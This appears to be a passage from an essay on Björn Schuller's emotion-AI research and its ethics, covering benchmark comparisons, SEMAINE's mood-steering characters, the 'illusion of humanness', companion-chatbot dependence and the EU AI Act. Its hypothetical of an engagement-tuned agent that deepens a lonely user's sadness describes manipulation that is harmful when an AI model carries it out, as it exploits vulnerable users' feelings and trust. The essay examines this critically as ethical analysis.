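| Material | General model | Specialised model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments from Reddit | GPT-4: 47.0% | RoBERTa: 62.8% | 14.3% |
| Photographs of faces | LLaVA 1.5: 39.3% | ViT–FER: 43.9% | 14.3% |

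The general models did far better than guessing but worse than the specialised ones. The gap looks much narrower for faces, where the comparison favours the general model because the specialised model had trained on a different collection of pictures from the one used in the test. RoBERTa, the specialised text model, had trained on some 36,000 comments from the same collection as its test. GPT-4 did beat RoBERTa at spotting disgust, by 66 per cent to 45.

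These results support a modest version of Schuller's argument, that useful emotional abilities can appear without emotion-specific training. They do not show that the specialised parts are obsolete, although the models tested, from 2023 and 2024, are now old. Schuller and colleagues also warn that the models may have been trained on the test material, in which case they may "only reverberate with what they have already seen".

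Speech, Schuller's own speciality, was the exception. Schuller and colleagues titled that part of their article "The speech modality has (not yet) changed" because they could find no suitable general model to test. One candidate had already been trained on labelled emotional speech, so its success would not have shown that the ability can emerge without such training. In slides for a 2025 keynote, Schuller still put a question mark after "emergent" analysis of audio.

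Suitable models have since arrived, and the results are mixed. *VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) compared speech language models across 35 collections in 15 languages. Without extra training, the models were worse than specialised recognisers at picking the single correct emotion, but they came closer to the spread of opinion among human listeners. This is an advantage because raters often disagree.

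*Audio System One Model* (2026) describes a small emotion recognizer built on existing speech and text encoders. It outperformed six general audio models on emotional speech, with a clear lead on unfamiliar recordings whose words carried no emotion. When the words did carry emotion, the general models relied mostly on them. SEMAINE's software had similarly relied on keywords to estimate valence. Some training on the voice still seems worthwhile for an agent that has to notice when "I'm fine" sounds miserable.

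Recognising emotion is also only part of what an agent like Alice has to do. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) covers nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and finds that those best at identifying emotions often failed to stay empathetic through a conversation. Newer models have since replaced these and may do better. Schuller's comparison measured emotion recognition, and a high score on that is not enough to predict how well a model will respond to emotion.

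## Do agents that simulate empathy deceive or manipulate, and what has Schuller said?

SEMAINE's gloomy character Obadiah can tell a tired user "It wears you down, doesn't it?" without understanding anything about the user's day. Critics can object that he seems to understand when he doesn't, that he tries to change how the user feels, or that the rapport he builds may benefit his owner more than the user.

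Schuller has written about all of these concerns, but in general terms. His ethics papers from 2016 and 2022 discuss neither SEMAINE's characters nor Alice, so applying them to the two projects takes some inference. Roddy Cowie, who led SEMAINE's psychologists, has written more fully about deception.

### Is it deception to seem to understand?

The broadest charge is that affective computing is deceptive by nature, because it gives the impression that machines feel. In *Ethical issues in affective computing*, a handbook chapter from about 2013, Cowie replies that this would also condemn things that people accept. The charge rests on the assumption that people treat a sign of emotion as a declaration that somebody is having a feeling. But few people think it dishonest to whistle cheerfully when afraid, and nobody minds that dolls and the *Mona Lisa* have no feelings behind their faces.

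Cowie argues that people do mind getting a false impression of how a system will behave. If an agent shows some of the behaviour that goes with an emotion, people tend to assume that the rest will follow. He calls this "pars pro toto" (part for the whole) reasoning. Pupils whose on-screen tutor looks and sounds caring may come to rely on it for help it can't give. In a sense they are deceiving themselves, but Cowie thinks designers can hardly disclaim responsibility, because the inference is so typically human. He knows of no simple remedy, but suggests asking users to help identify likely misunderstandings during design.

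SEMAINE does fairly well by this standard. The team briefed users on the characters' limits beforehand, so a student had little reason to expect real help from Poppy. But a briefing may lose its effect once the conversation starts. In the final experiment, users who knew the characters understood very little still seem to have judged the characters' remarks partly by their delivery.

Cowie quotes a narrower principle from the UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), under which designers should not use "the illusion of emotions and intent" to exploit vulnerable users. The council wrote it for robots, but Cowie thinks that anyone who accepts it should apply it to virtual agents too. The principle forbids only this use of the illusion, so SEMAINE's laboratory sessions with briefed adults would comply, but using the same software to encourage care home residents to spend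 money would not.

That example raises the question of who is responsible for later uses of SEMAINE's software, most of which the project released as open source. Cowie expects that if a team built a system with no intention to deceive and others adapted it to do so, the law and the public would hold the original team responsible unless it had taken active steps against foreseeable abuse. On this view, SEMAINE's developers have some responsibility for what others do with the characters. The argument is weaker for the Munich group's openSMILE because it measures voices and doesn't simulate anything.

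Schuller's clearest position on deception is in *Ethical Awareness in Paralinguistics* (Batliner, Neumann and colleagues, 2022), which he co-wrote. The paper classifies the ethical risks of software that analyses or produces tone of voice and similar signals. Schuller and his co-authors accept that emotional responses make a conversation more natural and enjoyable, but they warn of an "illusion of humanness", in which a machine simulates emotional intelligence it does not have. For transparency, they argue that developers should tell users that the system is analysing their voice and whether the analysis affects its replies, which goes further than warning users that the characters understand little.

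Publicity for the field is often less careful. The Institute of Digital Games' *Empathy in Silicon* (2025), which advertised a talk by Schuller, promises progress towards machines that "do not just compute but care". It also warns of "the risks of emotional illusion", and taking the promise literally would be an example of that illusion. The institute may have written the text itself, so these phrases may not be Schuller's.

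Michel Valstar, who coordinated ARIA-VALUSPA, describes a clip of David Hanson, the maker of the robot Sophia, in *Ethics in Affective Computing*, a post on the blog of his company BLUESKEYE AI. In the clip, Hanson agreed with a presenter that Sophia was "basically alive". Valstar says this misinforms the public. He also regrets using the phrase "fully automatic facial action analysis" in a paper title, since journalists and the public may take such words literally.

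### May a machine move a person's mood?

SEMAINE's designers wrote characters to draw users towards particular moods, including anger and gloom. Nobody measured whether this worked, but the attempt still needs a justification. Changing someone's mood is not wrong in itself, since comedians and sad songs do it too.

Cowie discusses two principles that could separate acceptable influence from manipulation. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander proposed in 1999 that designers should never try to persuade users of anything the designers would not consent to be persuaded of themselves. Baumann and Döring argued that emotion-oriented systems should do nothing that users, as autonomous people, "do not or cannot endorse". The second principle works better here because it depends on the user. A healthy researcher might agree to let Obadiah depress them for three minutes, but someone recovering from depression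 might not.

A psychology student in SEMAINE's final experiment is an adult who has agreed to take part. Each conversation lasts about three minutes, and she meets cheerful Poppy as well as Obadiah. This looks acceptable, with two reservations. First, she is taking part for course credit, and the American Psychological Association's ethics code, which Cowie recommends as a guide, has separate provisions for student participants and for inducements. Second, she may know that Obadiah is gloomy without knowing that the software picks his lines to make her gloomier, and her consent covers this only if someone has explained it to her.

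If a subscription app used the same rule, a lonely man might sign up for company and talk to it every evening. The Obadiah character would agree with him when he sounded sad and try to bring him down when he sounded cheerful. He would probably object if he understood this, so the app would fail Baumann and Döring's test even if he had ticked a box accepting its terms.

A company might build such a product without intending harm. Obadiah scored best of the four characters in SEMAINE's automatic system, so a developer who tuned an agent purely for engagement could end up with one that reinforces sadness. That result came from thirty students, so it is weak evidence of what lonely customers would like. Still, people can enjoy a conversation that isn't good for them. A relentlessly cheerful agent could also do harm, for instance by distracting someone from a problem they need to deal with.

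Cowie ends his chapter with a list of duties for the field, including making interactions with machines more likely to produce positive feelings and less likely to produce negative ones. He also argues that impolite communication can threaten people's self-respect. Spike, SEMAINE's angry character, seems to go against both principles, although Cowie does not discuss him. The project's best defence is that users knew what Spike was like and could switch to another character, much as people choose to watch a horror film.

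Batliner and colleagues call an application "critical" if its errors would defeat its purpose, and "intrusive" if its purpose can have serious consequences for the user's finances or health, whether good or bad. When a Sensitive Artificial Listener misreads a voice, it usually makes an odd remark. When it reads the voice correctly and picks an effective reply, it may change how the user feels. Better emotion recognition therefore reduces errors but worsens the problem of influence over the user's feelings.

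SEMAINE's characters are hard to place in their classification. They say that emotionally expressive systems tend to be intrusive because they can influence the user's emotions. But they class believable characters, such as those in games, as generally neither intrusive nor critical, and they call simple emotional backchannelling "harmless". That is probably true of a nod, but SEMAINE's characters are designed to move the user toward a particular mood, and whether that can be called harmless depends on the setting.

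Schuller's more recent interests could increase a machine's influence over people. The slides for his 2025 keynote cover software that detects flattery and a blueprint for "charismatic" AI. But under the heading "Emotion = Friendly AI?", they also suggest that an AI could model empathic concern and consider how its actions affect others. He seems to see artificial emotion as a possible safeguard too, though the question mark suggests he has not settled the matter.

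### Whom does rapport serve?

In Naratek's 2022 article *AI with EQ*, Schuller says that people with depression are often "much more likely to open up to an AI than to a human psychiatrist" because they feel more at ease. He was working on depression screening at the time. If he is right, an agent that builds rapport could reach people who would otherwise hide their symptoms.

The article gives no data for the remark, and a person who opens up still needs someone to act on what they disclose. Some patients may also speak freely because they believe no human is listening. If so, an honest notice that a doctor or a company will see the results could make them less open, which would give a developer a reason to keep the notice vague.

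The same openness has commercial value. In the same article, the philosopher of technology Armin Grunwald warns that companies could exploit "emotionally weak moments" to sell people expensive products. His warning is plausible, since Batliner and colleagues cite an Amazon patent that describes choosing advertisements based on a speaker's mood or health. They class emotion-aware advertising as intrusive and say its methods are unlikely to be transparent.

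Dependence is a risk that develops more slowly. In *Normative Issues of Affective Computing*, Tuschling and Weber-Guskar review research on social chatbots, which people use for company. They report that these chatbots reduce loneliness and sometimes help with mild mental health problems, but sometimes encourage suicidal tendencies, lead to addiction or worsen psychosis. They do not say how common each outcome is, so their review does not show whether the typical user is better or worse off.

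The chatbot Replika shows how strong the attachment can become. In the position paper *Feeling Machines*, Chavan, Cenaj and colleagues (2025) report that users described grief and betrayal when Replika's maker altered or removed some features, including erotic role play. The co-authors, who include Elisabeth André, who also worked on Alice, add that people can form deep attachments even when they know full well that they are talking to a machine. Users given a briefing like SEMAINE's might therefore still become dependent on an agent, even if they are not deceived. The paper recommends educating users about how these systems work and keeping a human involved in sensitive areas such as mental health.

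SEMAINE's characters differed from these chatbots in ways that probably made dependence unlikely. They spoke from a fixed script, in a laboratory, for a few minutes at a time. Chavan and colleagues describe companion products as available around the clock, designed to affirm users and unlikely to challenge them. SEMAINE's Spike, by contrast, challenged nearly everyone. Alice was more like a companion because she could recognise a returning visitor and resume the conversation, but her purpose was to talk about a book.

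Batliner and colleagues also recognise the danger of dependence. They consider chatbots generally not intrusive, but make an exception for social ones such as Xiaoice, because people talk to them for many hours and risk becoming addicted. In his 2025 keynote, Schuller presented a list of requirements for digital mental health tools. One is to put users' interests first, which includes asking who funds a tool and who controls and uses its data. These questions also apply to Schuller, who co-founded a company that sells voice analysis.

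### How Schuller's views have developed

In *Can a computer tell what you're thinking?*, an interview for the World Economic Forum, Schuller (2015) was asked whether computers that can hear and understand people were a little scary. He answered that people still control their voices and know how to hide their feelings. He later said that his first aim was for computers to have "a similar level of emotional and social intelligence as people", and that they might eventually go further.

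Just before giving that reassurance, he had said that computers could detect depression, Parkinson's disease, alcohol and, to some degree, heart rate from a voice. This weakens the reassurance, because people cannot easily hide these by choosing their words carefully. By 2022, he told Naratek that his group was developing technology to help people conceal their emotions from recognition systems, alongside its work on the systems themselves. This suggests that he no longer thought self-control was enough, though he did not say so.

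*Multimodal Sentiment Analysis in the Wild*, a 2016 paper by Schuller, Ganascia and Devillers, is mainly about data and mistakes. Its example is SEWA, an EU project that had recorded 398 people from six cultural backgrounds watching advertisements and then discussing them by video chat. The paper explains how the project obtained consent, and why removing names could not make the recordings anonymous when anyone who knew the participants could recognise their faces and voices.

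Schuller and his co-authors also warn that people too readily assume a computer's measurement of emotion is objective. In one planned use of SEWA's technology, a social game that pairs strangers by video, a wrong reading could convince a player that the other person dislikes them. In a job interview, it could keep someone from getting the job. Ganascia and Devillers were SEWA's external ethics advisers, so they knew the project well but were not entirely independent of it.

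The paper contains little about systems that read people correctly and then influence them. The 2022 taxonomy covers this much better, including concerns about intrusive applications and the illusion of humanness. Over these years, Schuller's published concerns broadened from how researchers collect and interpret emotional data to include what an emotional machine may do to its users.

Schuller's recent media appearances reflect both his hopes and these concerns. In March 2025, he appeared in a television documentary about AI therapy. MCML's *Björn Schuller Was Featured on ARTE TV* (2025) mentions an app from his team that might one day serve as a virtual therapist. That December, he was a guest on an episode of a German science programme that also covered the ethics of empathic AI, according to MCML's *Björn Schuller Guest on ZDF’s Terra X* (2025). MCML reports that an August 2026 magazine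 article featuring him covered the limitations of training emotion recognition on human labels.

### The EU's rules and Valstar's objection

The EU's AI Act restricts emotion recognition most heavily where people would find it hard to refuse. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* explains that a ban on the technology in workplaces and educational institutions took effect on 2 February 2025, with limited exceptions for medical and safety purposes. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* emphasises that other uses remain legal.

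Outside those settings, the main protection is disclosure. Since August 2026, anyone who uses an emotion recognition system has had to inform the people exposed to it and follow EU data protection law, with exceptions for criminal investigations, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Providers of AI that interacts directly with people must also make sure users know they are dealing with a machine.

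The EU changed other parts of the Act just before these duties began. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), entered into force on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). It postpones the stricter duties for high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including emotion recognition systems, to 2 December 2027. The duty to tell people they are talking to a machine was not delayed, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

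A company that offered Poppy as an app in the EU today would therefore have to tell users that they are talking to a machine and that it is analysing their emotions. A museum could use a version of Alice that reads visitors' faces if it told them, but a school generally could not use that version on its pupils, even with their consent.

Valstar thinks this last restriction goes too far. On his company's blog, he calls the outright ban in education "a shame", because software that detects when students are bored or frustrated could help teachers adapt their lessons. According to Business Reporter's *The ban of the EU's AI Act on emotion AI*, he has also objected that the ban could rule out low-risk uses such as training doctors to be more empathetic. Valstar is now chief executive of BLUESKEYE AI, which sells software that analyses faces and voices, so he has a commercial interest in looser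 rules. His examples are still reasonable, but a pupil can't easily opt out of a lesson, and a school that installs the software to improve teaching could later use it to judge pupils.

BLUESKEYE AI tells customers that they can legally use its products to measure "apparent emotion", because the Act permits software to recognise smiles and other visible expressions. That argument is strongest when the software recognises only the expressions themselves, which may reveal little about what a person feels. Schuller told Naratek, for example, that frustration often involves a brief smile that has nothing to do with joy. He added that modern systems learn to recognise frustration directly, without first identifying the smile. A system that labels a pupil "frustrated" is much closer to what the Act forbids in schools than one that only detects a smile.
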